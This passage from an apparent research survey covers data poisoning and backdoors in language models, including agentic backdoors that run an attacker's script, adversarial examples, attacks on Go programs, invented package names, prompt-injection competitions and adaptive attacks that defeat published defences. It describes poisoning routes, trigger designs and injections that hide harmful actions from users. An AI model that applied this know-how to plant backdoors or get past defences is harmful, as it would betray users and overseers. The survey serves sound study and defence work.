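The results in *ToxScreen* (2026) are much less regular. A backdoor that disabled refusals worked 72% to 82% of the time in models with 8 and 12 billion parameters, but was weak in models with 4 billion or fewer. Another, which steered the sentiment of answers, worked at 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters but failed completely at 7 and 70 billion. A third caused wrong classifications in nearly every model, but worked only 2% to 15% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B, the model that most easily learned to stop refusing. A developer can't infer from size alone, or from one failed attack,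 that a model is hard to poison.

### Getting poisoned text into the data

In all these experiments the researchers put the poisoned data into the training set themselves, but an outside attacker would have to get it into a set that other people control. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) studies how an attacker could do this. One method is to buy expired domains that appear in datasets distributed as lists of web addresses. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that about $60 would buy domains accounting for 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images.

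Their other method is to make malicious edits to Wikipedia just before its contents are copied for reuse, which happens on a predictable schedule. The copy keeps the edits even if a moderator reverses them minutes later. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens this way.

However, Wikipedia is only a tiny part of a modern training set, supplying 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open collection used to train language models. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, instead examined the comment sections of ordinary websites. To avoid harming real sites, they took crawled copies of web pages, replaced the existing comments with poisoned ones and ran the pages through Dolma 3's text extraction and filters.

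They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At an estimated success rate of 0.13% per page, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents would have to try about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. About 6,300 pages would be enough if the attacker tried only pages with comments and all of them accepted the post. The estimated success rate is based on one filtering pipeline and on pages that a public crawler had already visited. It may also be too high, because some sites block automated posts in ways that a saved page doesn't show.

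A further problem with combining this estimate and the 250-document result is that Graf and colleagues' comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents Souly and colleagues planted contained hundreds of random tokens. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. Spreading a belief may therefore be easier for an attacker than breaking a model.

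In *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks*, published in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. The poisoned models were more likely to give harmful medical answers, yet they matched clean models on the standard tests of medical knowledge. A hospital that chose a model by its test scores would not have detected the poisoning. The attack needed no trigger, so any patient's question on the affected subject could bring out the false claims.

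### Whether a backdoor survives later training

Text planted on the web enters a model during pretraining, so any backdoor it creates must survive a good deal of further training before anyone uses the model. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found in *Sleeper Agents* that backdoors in versions of Anthropic's Claude survived safety training, particularly in larger models. But they had inserted these backdoors by fine-tuning, which someone who can only publish text on the web can't do. For backdoors planted in pretraining, the early evidence was mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that backdoors that made a model produce gibberish persisted, while those that made it comply with harmful requests mostly did not. Souly and colleagues report in an appendix that their pretraining backdoors didn't survive, though they do not claim to have tested realistic safety training.

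Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied how a backdoor planted in a web corpus carries over to a working agent. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, and then trained the models on clean data to type commands into a terminal. The backdoor made the agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker could rewrite the script at any time, so a single fixed command gave lasting control over the agent's actions.

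The researchers wrote the poison in two styles. Some documents were sample conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the malicious command. Others were ordinary technical prose, such as a note on a software change, that stated the rule as a fact. They also tried two triggers: a string of odd punctuation, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it, and any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could turn up in the victim's own request. After all the later training, the success rates for the largest model were:

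| Style of the poison | File path as trigger | Odd punctuation as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Rule stated in prose | 92.7% | 10.5% |
| Sample conversations | 3.2% | 0.0% |

A prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, so the success rate for a single attempt can be much lower. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations in later training overwrite a learned way of replying, but do not correct what a model has wrongly learned about which command a situation calls for. The poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, and without the trigger they produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

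However, 0.1% of the data here meant about 500,000 documents. The punctuation trigger still worked on 1.4% of prompts with 2,500 documents and on 0.8% with 50,000. Each of these figures comes from a single training run, and the researchers attribute the higher rate with fewer documents to noise. A small number of documents can apparently have a lasting effect, but this backdoor needed far more than 250 to work reliably.

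Success also rose with size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest with the file-path trigger. Graf and colleagues found the reverse after clean fine-tuning, with their smallest model keeping about 40% of the poison's effect and the two largest keeping less than 15%. Their poison had no trigger and favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, poison at 0.1% of tokens raised this preference by 19 percentage points, and clean fine-tuning reduced the increase to 2.6 points. The two experiments differ in behaviour, trigger and later training, so neither justifies a general rule about whether poison lasts longer in larger models.

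### Traits hidden in harmless-looking examples

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that this can pass on traits with no visible connection to the text. For example, a student trained on lists of numbers written by a teacher with a preference for owls developed the same preference. The student had to start from the same base model as the teacher, so an attacker using this method would need to know which model the victim is training.

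In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that a teacher model can pass a preference to students from other model families, even through filtered training data. They told a teacher to love a target, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, and to answer ordinary requests concisely. They then deleted every answer in which a keyword list or another model detected the target. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching brevity, but students trained on them still acquired the preference. These included OpenAI's GPT-4.1 when the teacher was Google's Gemma 3.

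The effect of this attack depended on the share of poisoned examples in the training data. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had the same effect as 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. This conflicts with the finding of Souly and colleagues, most likely because their attack used a trigger and this one did not. Every clean example counteracts an attack meant to make a model favour Catholicism everywhere, but examples without a trigger do not contradict a behaviour that should appear only after one.

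Adding clean data to a corrupted training set may even reinforce the corruption. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model that always answered in German write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 lists that an ordinary model had written for other users, the student answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never for other names.

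Longer training does not explain this, because the same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German. Clarke and colleagues offer a regression model as a possible explanation. In simplified form, let *a* be the part of the trait that the model attributes to the task of writing numbers, and *b* the part it attributes to the name Michael. The poisoned examples always contain both, so they require only that

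*a* + *b* = 1.

Trained only on this data, the model tends to attribute the trait to the task, so it doesn't show the trait when Michael asks for a short story. The clean examples contain the task without the trait, so the task's contribution, *a*, must be 0. This leaves the name's contribution, *b*, at 1, and the name becomes a trigger.

The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the name from the poisoned examples, and it needed a minimum number of them. With 100,000 poisoned examples, a small Gemma model learned to answer in German without any clean data in one run. The researchers also found the same pattern in an experiment without a teacher model. They trained Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for a bird and the answer was an obsolete name from an 1838 book. The rate at which the model wrote like a 19th-century author rose from 8.1% to 71.9% when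 they added examples that gave other users current bird names.

### Flaws that nobody planted

Most faults in training data are accidents, and their overall effect depends on the share of bad data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted part of the pretraining text and measured how much worse the models predicted clean text. The damage was roughly proportional to the corrupted share, *ε*, raised to a power *a*.

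The paper proves that the power *a* should normally be 2 when the training problem is smooth, so cutting the errors to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth. The measured power was not a whole number. The paper's explanation is that some rare examples carry a lot of information, and limiting the influence of extreme examples keeps out some errors but also throws away some of this information. In one case of the paper's simplified model, *a* is only 1/2, so cutting the errors to a hundredth cuts the damage only to a tenth. The link from this model to real language models is still a hypothesis.

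Wrong labels are common even in the data used to test models. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels in ten popular test sets were wrong. In training data, scattered mistakes mostly make a model less accurate, but mistakes that share a visible feature can teach it to associate that feature with the wrong label.

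Clarke and colleagues put a white patch in the corner of 500 images of handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled images without the patch, the share of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s that the model read as 7s rose from 9.8% to 60.5%. The researchers planted these errors, but a scanner that left a mark on one badly labelled batch of forms would create the same kind of data by accident. Anyone who discovered that the model associates the mark with a particular label could then draw it on a form to change how the model reads it.

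Gaps in the data are another weakness. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial systems that classify faces by gender and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, against at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. They also found that widely used face datasets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people. Gaps may also help attackers who poison training data. Graf and colleagues point out that it may be easier to saturate the available text in a language with few web pages, though they did not test this.

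Misleading correlations are the flaw an attacker can exploit most directly, because the model already contains something close to a trigger. Gururangan and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, studied a dataset in which paid workers read a caption and wrote one sentence that followed from it, one that contradicted it and one that did neither. Workers often used words such as "nobody" in contradictions. A classifier that never saw the captions could sort about 67% of the sentences correctly, compared with about a third by guessing.

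Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, showed that an attacker can exploit this habit. They searched for a single word to put in front of sentences that did follow from their captions. Adding the word reduced a model's accuracy on those sentences from about 90% to below 1%. The words that worked were ones that the dataset's writers had tended to use in contradictions. The attack had much the same effect as data poisoning, although nobody had poisoned the data.

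Developers can also create such a cue while trying to make a model safer. In inoculation prompting, they take training examples that contain bad behaviour and add an instruction asking for that behaviour, so that the model will not misbehave without the instruction. Clarke and colleagues did this with examples of reward hacking and mixed in clean answers under a normal prompt. Qwen3-8B then gave misaligned answers to 15.7% of general questions with the instruction, compared with 6.7% after training on the reward-hacking examples alone. Its behaviour under the normal prompt did not change.

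An instruction with similar wording, which the model had not seen in training, produced part of the same effect, so an attacker would not need to know the exact text. They would still need a place to put it. In this experiment the instruction was in the system prompt, which outsiders can't normally edit.

### How well the defences work

Filtering is the cheapest defence because it happens before any money is spent on training. The share of poisoned documents a filter must remove depends on how many the attacker can plant. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed and attacks with 250 succeeded, so removing 60% is enough if the attacker plants 250 documents, but the filter must remove 99% if the attacker plants 10,000. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, ordinary quality filters, which are not designed to detect poison, stopped 94.5% of the comment pages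 that reached them, but an attacker can make up for this by posting more comments.

Filters work well against poisoned examples that look odd. When Draganov and colleagues tested their filters on a known backdoor dataset, both a word-frequency check and a language model acting as judge found every example containing the unusual trigger word. On their own poisoned datasets, no filter in their main tests flagged more than 6% of the examples, about the same proportion as on clean data. This was true even of a judge that was given the attack's target and method.

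Removing the flagged examples barely affected the result. GPT-4.1 named Catholicism as its favourite religion 66% of the time after training on data filtered by the informed judge, against 64% after training on data with a random tenth removed. Having another model paraphrase every answer lowered the rate to 44%. A classifier trained on samples of the actual poison stopped one of four attacks on GPT-4.1 Mini, but the other three still succeeded between 34% and 56% of the time. Draganov and colleagues tested only datasets of short answers and did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern.

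The German experiment shows another problem with checking data. A cautious developer might fine-tune a small model on a suspicious file, see nothing wrong and approve it, but the file could still create a backdoor when combined with the rest of the training set. Clarke and colleagues therefore warn against auditing datasets in isolation, though testing every file in combination with all the others would take far more work.

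Provenance records show where each piece of data came from, so using them does not require recognising the poison. Banerjee and Aarne recommend them as part of data auditing, which they call significantly underdeveloped. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages with open comment forms, and comparing copies of a page over time to find text that strangers have added. They did not measure how much poison either step would remove. Provenance records would do little to stop poison from a trusted supplier who had unknowingly used a poisoned teacher model, although they would help a developer find the affected models afterwards.

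A developer can instead look for a backdoor in the trained model. Draganov and colleagues asked their poisoned models direct questions, such as what their favourite thing was, and had GPT-5 judge whether anything seemed wrong. GPT-5 flagged the model in every test of the simple attack, but it also flagged a clean model in 30% of tests. The questions worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger. Petri, an automated auditing tool in which one model questions another, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones in either case.

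Poisoning that goes undetected in both the data and the model may still be detectable in the harmful output. Alber and colleagues checked the medical claims in their models' answers against a database of known relationships between drugs, diseases and other medical concepts, and caught 91.9% of the harmful content. This works for medicine because such databases exist. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking each command before it runs, because the attacker's command has to appear then, whatever the trigger was.

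*SilentCall* reports that a series of checks on an agent's calls to other software detected all the backdoored calls in a test of 10,007. The checks raised false alarms on 1.73% of harmless calls and caused an average delay of about half a second. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 harmless calls a day would set off about 17 false alarms, which somebody would have to deal with.

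## Experiments on brittle model behaviour

A model trained on clean data can still fail on an input that an attacker has chosen. Researchers first studied this in image classifiers because they can measure exactly how much an attacker has changed a picture.

### Altered pictures and road signs

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For each picture, they searched for the smallest change that would make a network give a wrong label of their choosing. The search worked on every picture they tried. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a whole set of pictures as ostriches after changes that were hard to see.

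Random changes did far less harm than targeted ones. In a small network that read handwritten digits, targeted changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors.

Some adversarial examples also fooled networks other than the one they were made for, including networks trained on entirely different pictures. A black-box attacker can therefore prepare an attack on their own model and try it on someone else's, though success rates vary. Between two digit networks that differed only in the size of their layers, 6.6% of the examples made for one fooled the other, while 20.3% did so in the opposite direction.

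An attacker who alters a road sign can't control every pixel the classifier receives, as they could with an image file, because the camera's distance, angle and lighting vary. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) therefore looked for one pattern that would fool a classifier across many photographs and simulated views of a stop sign. They confined the pattern to patches that resembled graffiti and penalised colours that a printer couldn't reproduce. With the resulting black and white stickers on the sign, their classifier misread it in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. However, they had built the classifier themselves and had white-box access to it, and its output didn't control a car.

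*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success against one commercial system on the road. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from best-selling brands in the United States. They tried to hide stop signs and speed limit signs, using published attacks prepared on other AI models. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, although one function of one car failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

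A likely reason is that these cars remember a sign, once they have detected it, until they have driven past. To hide a sign, an attacker must therefore fool the car every time it looks. If each look is independent and the attack works with probability *p*, it hides the sign for all *n* looks with probability

*p*ⁿ.

An attack that works 90% of the time would hide a sign for 20 looks in a row only 12% of the time. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because a single success is enough. An attack that works only 10% of the time would succeed at least once in 20 looks 88% of the time. Successive video frames are not independent, so these figures exaggerate the difference, but Wang and colleagues found the same pattern. When they took the memory into account, some hiding attacks that had seemed to work 50% to 90% of the time succeeded at most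 6.6% of the time.

An attack's high success rate against a classifier is therefore weak evidence that it would work against a car that uses the classifier. Laboratory studies can be narrow in other ways. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) examined 32 studies of attacks that change as little as one pixel and criticised the studies for relying on toy benchmarks and a small range of datasets.

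### Patterns that are useful but fragile

The linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues explains how small changes add up, but not why a model comes to depend on patterns that small changes can reverse. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that models depend on these patterns because the patterns really do help them classify pictures.

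They define a feature *f* as a function that assigns a number to each picture *x*, such as a score for how furry it looks. If the correct label *y* is 1 or −1, the feature is useful when the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every picture. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy on unaltered pictures, so it does not discourage a model from using features that are useful but not robust.

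To test the idea, the researchers used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. They might take a picture of a dog, pick the class "cat" at random, and alter the picture slightly until an ordinary model classified it as a cat. They would then add it to a new training set with the label "cat". Nearly every picture in this set looked mislabelled to a person.

A model trained only on these pictures classified 63.3% of normal test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% after ordinary training. The visible dog couldn't have taught the model about cats, so the model must have learned from the slight alteration, and pictures of real cats must contain something similar. In a harder version, the researchers assigned the wrong labels by a fixed rule, so the visible contents consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The model still classified 43.7% of the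 test pictures correctly.

This helps explain why attacks transfer between models. Two models trained on similar pictures are likely to pick up the same fragile features, so a change that exploits them can fool both. It also means removing labelling mistakes from the training data won't remove the weakness.

Other researchers dispute how much the explanation covers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile features are useful in the way natural features are, since a useful feature should also help with other kinds of learning. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) argue that some adversarial examples do not use such features at all and instead exploit a weakness in one particular copy of a model.

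To distinguish blind spots from fragile features, they retrained the same network from four different random starting points. If an altered picture fooled only the original copy, they attributed the failure to a blind spot. They also made pictures designed to fool only the original copy, then flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured them slightly. The model returned to the correct label for 85.7% of these pictures, whereas ordinary adversarial pictures kept their false label 95.1% of the time. Blind spots accounted for a sizeable share of successful attacks when the permitted changes were very small, while larger changes mostly exploited fragile features.

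Both explanations can therefore be right about different attacks. An attacker can prepare for a defence that slightly alters incoming pictures to avoid blind spots. Eykholt and colleagues, for example, designed their stickers to survive changes in angle, distance and brightness.

### Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training shows a model adversarial examples together with the correct answers. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as one optimisation problem inside another:

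minimise over *θ* the average of [the maximum of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *η*, *y*) over permitted *η*].

The inner problem is the evasion attack, and the outer problem is training, in which the developer now looks for parameters *θ* that keep the worst damage small.

For each batch of pictures, the algorithm first changes the pixels randomly within the cap *ε*. It computes the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the loss, and trims any change that exceeds the cap. After several such steps, it trains the model on the altered pictures with their correct labels. It then repeats the attack on the updated model, so the altered pictures change as the model improves.

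The attack must be repeated throughout training, because a model that sees only a fixed set of adversarial examples can learn to handle those and remain vulnerable to others. The multi-step attack is also stronger than the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, so a model that resists the single-step attack may still fail against the multi-step one.

The best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 classified 46% of pictures correctly under their strongest attacks, and the best on handwritten digits more than 89%. They restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and found that it always ended at a similar loss. This suggests that an attacker who uses gradients won't easily find a change that causes a much higher loss. The result isn't a proof, so a better attack could still lower the accuracy. A network that resists small changes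 to every pixel may also still be fooled by a large sticker.

Adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures. Mądry and colleagues' larger CIFAR-10 network got 95.2% of them right after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Training also took much longer, because with seven attack steps before each update, the computer had to work through the network about eight times instead of once. Networks also had to be larger to resist attacks than to classify unaltered pictures accurately.

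A model can sometimes be made more robust without losing accuracy. Szegedy and colleagues reduced the error rate of a small digit-recognition network from 1.6% to below 1.2% by adding adversarial examples to its training data. Ilyas and colleagues describe one mathematical setting in which robustness and accuracy conflict, and another in which a perfectly robust and accurate classifier exists but ordinary training fails to find it.

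A less computationally demanding approach would be to remove the fragile features from the training pictures and then train a model normally. Ilyas and colleagues did this and obtained some robustness. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the cleaned pictures still contained fragile features. Under attacks that changed brightness by up to 8 of the 256 steps, their model gave the right answer only 2.0% of the time, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training.

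Progress on the standard benchmark has been slow. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached about 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, when the best models were close to 100% on unaltered pictures. They predicted that further scaling would level off at about 90%. Human accuracy would also level off near there, because some of the altered pictures no longer clearly belong to their original class. A score of 100% is therefore not a sensible target, but even the best model was well short of human performance.

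### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Image classifiers might be fragile because they are not good enough at their task. The board game Go offers a way to test that idea, because the best Go programs play far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat one of these programs, KataGo.

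An attacking program played repeatedly against a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo and received a reward for winning. It could query the copy's network to predict KataGo's replies, which an ordinary opponent can't do, but it had no access to the parameters. After this training, the attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Giving KataGo more computing time lowered the attacker's win rate, but the attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million simulated continuations per move.

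The attacker played Go so poorly that human amateurs could easily beat it. It beat KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, a danger that KataGo did not detect until it was too late. The same trick worked against other leading programs, and human experts learned to use it without help from a computer.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three repairs. The first was a version of KataGo trained on positions that its developers had built to teach it about the attack. The second went through repeated rounds in which the researchers trained a new attacker and then trained KataGo against it. The third replaced the network with a different design, a vision transformer. The repairs gave some protection against known attacks, but newly trained attackers won 91% of their games against the first, 81% against the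 second and 78% against the third. Most of these attackers had found new ways to use the ring.

A Go program trains against versions of itself, which play well and so rarely produce the strange positions that the attacker exploits. Its average strength is therefore a poor guide to how it plays in its worst games, even though Go should favour robustness because the rules never change and all the training is against a competitive opponent. In the experiments, the attacker can play a very large number of practice games against a fixed target, which a real service could restrict. This restriction would offer less protection against an attack that transfers between programs, because the attacker could practise on a different one.

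### Software packages that do not exist

An attacker can exploit some failures of language models without sending the model any input. When a model writes code, its output often includes instructions to install packages from a public index, and sometimes a named package does not exist. If an attacker registers that name and uploads malicious code, the next person who follows the instructions installs it.

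*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, USENIX Security, 2025) measured how often language models recommend software packages that do not exist. The researchers had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, then checked the recommended packages against the public indexes. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models did not exist. The researchers collected 205,474 different invented names.

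An invented name is most valuable to an attacker if the model repeats it. The researchers took prompts that had led to invented names and reran each one ten times. In 43% of cases, the invented name appeared in all ten runs. An attacker could therefore ask common programming questions, note which false names recur, and register them.

The study measured how often models invent package names that an attacker could register, but did not follow any real attack through to an infected computer. Newer models have since replaced the ones it tested, so its percentages may not apply to current products. Further training greatly reduced the number of invented names, but the models' code then worked less often. Checking each name against the package index takes less work, but it stops working once an attacker has registered the name. A company can avoid this by letting programmers install only packages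 it has already reviewed, although they then have to wait for approval of anything new.

### How text in an email becomes a command

In prompt injection, the attacker supplies the input. An email assistant receives instructions and data in one stream, so the model has to work out which sentences to obey. It uses the markers that show where each part begins, the position of the text and the way it is written. Real instructions normally have an official tone, but anyone can write an email in that tone. Like the fragile features in pictures, tone is a helpful clue on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong answer.

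Experiments with adversarial images cap how much an attacker can change the picture, but text has no clear equivalent. An attacker who writes an email can choose any words, and the text may look like a routine notice. This makes it harder to define what a model should be robust to and to search all the possibilities automatically.

### Competitions to deceive agents

Researchers have used large competitions in which people try to deceive AI agents for prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and caused more than 62,000 violations of the agents' rules. The average success rate was 27.1% for indirect prompt injection and 5.7% for direct attacks, in which the attacker talks to the agent as its user.

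Those averages can't be shares of all attempts, since 62,000 is only about 3.4% of 1.8 million. They are more useful for comparing the two types of attack than for estimating how often an attack on a real product would work. A separate test used selected successful attacks from the competition. For most models, these attacks produced nearly every forbidden behaviour at least once in ten tries.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition that covered only indirect injection. It had 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios, in which agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent perform a harmful action and hide this from the user in its final answer. In one scenario, the attack had to make an agent that was checking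 for urgent emails mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

Participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents using tools (4.82%), followed by agents operating a computer (3.13%) and agents writing code (2.51%). Participants could not see the models' names, which made them less likely to avoid a model with a reputation for being hard to attack. Several of the companies whose models were tested helped to design the scenarios, and some of their staff co-wrote the paper.

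A rate of 0.5% can still matter, because sending another email costs almost nothing. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, 200 attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

The chances of a successful attack differed greatly between scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the main results, and withstood every attempt in the other 24. For all models, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, and participants showed no sign of running out of attacks.

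More capable models were not reliably safer. Success rates correlated only weakly (−0.31) with scores on a test of difficult science questions, and the correlation could have been due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, Kimi K2, had similar test scores but success rates of 8.5% and 4.8%. Which company trained a model, and how, seemed to matter more than its capability.

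The researchers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 of these that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who wants attacks that work on many models may therefore do best to develop them on a strong one. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all written by the same participant, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

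Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while a stranger sending an email would usually know neither. But real attackers can do things the competition ruled out, such as following up after the agent's first response. The competition tested models from 2025, mostly with step-by-step reasoning turned off, so the rates do not show how newer models perform.

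### When the attacker knows the defence

Developers often test a defence on a fixed list of known attacks. This is convenient because they can use the same test for different defences. But a real attacker can study a defence and design an attack to get round it, which is called an adaptive attack.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. Some of the defences were against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. The original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero for most of them.

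The automated attacks followed a common loop. A program proposed some candidate texts, tried them on the defended system, scored the results, and used the best ones to propose more. In some versions another language model rewrote the candidates, and in others the researchers trained that model to produce better ones. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. The results for the defences against prompt injection included these:

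| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Draw the model's attention to trusted text or repeat the user's request | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use a separate detector to screen text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate detector to screen text | 71% |
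| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with injected instructions, the fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two defences in the first row, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. These rates were correct for the attacks tested, but a buyer could learn almost nothing from them about how well the defences would stop an attacker who adapts.

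On a selected set of tasks and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together found a successful attack in every case. With image classifiers, by contrast, simple programs that followed gradients outperformed people. Prompts are harder for a program to search because changing one word can abruptly alter a model's behaviour, which leaves no smooth gradient to follow.

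Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and access to the detectors' confidence scores. They tested whether a defence could be broken and did not measure how expensive this would be for a criminal. A detector may still be worth having if it stops careless attackers. Making it strict enough to catch more of the successful attacks would also block more genuine messages, because many of those attacks looked like ordinary business messages.

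The experiment also shows why a failed attack is weak evidence of safety. One successful attack proves that a defence can be broken, but if researchers fail to break it, a better attacker might still succeed.

### Training the model or limiting its powers

Developers can train a model to resist deception, or build the surrounding software so that a deceived model can do little harm. Most do both, but they disagree about how much protection the model itself can provide.

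One argument for training is that models in the same competition differed greatly. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed seventeenfold, which would be unlikely if the training recipe had no effect. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the attacks they had collected, Gemini 3 Pro failed 16% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 45%. Training also leaves the assistant free to handle unexpected requests, and Shi and colleagues found no noticeable loss in Gemini's other abilities. But no one had designed the replayed attacks for Gemini 3 Pro, and the results of Nasr and colleagues suggest that such tests can make a model appear much safer than it is.

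The case for limiting the model's powers assumes that some attacks will succeed. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that divides the assistant's work between two models. One sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other extracts information from the emails but can't send messages or use other tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from, and blocks any action that breaks a rule, such as sending a private document to an address that appeared in a stranger's email.

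This protection doesn't depend on recognising a malicious sentence, so better wording doesn't help the attacker change the plan. But it makes the assistant less useful. On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended system. It also needed nearly three times as many tokens for a typical task, which makes it slower and more expensive. Someone also has to write the rules, and users who must approve every unusual action may start approving them without reading.

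Dziemian and colleagues favour this sort of restriction in addition to training, because the same attacks worked on models from different companies. Nasr and colleagues defeated 12 defences, but none of these separated planning from reading in this way, so their results aren't evidence against the approach.

But rules about actions can't prevent every harm. An assistant has to read untrusted emails to summarise them, and an attacker may only want the summary to be wrong. In the contract scenario, email assistants routinely mark messages as read, and leaving a message out of the summary requires no special permission. A rule against sending private data to strangers would not stop the user from missing the deadline.

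## Experiments on proxy objectives

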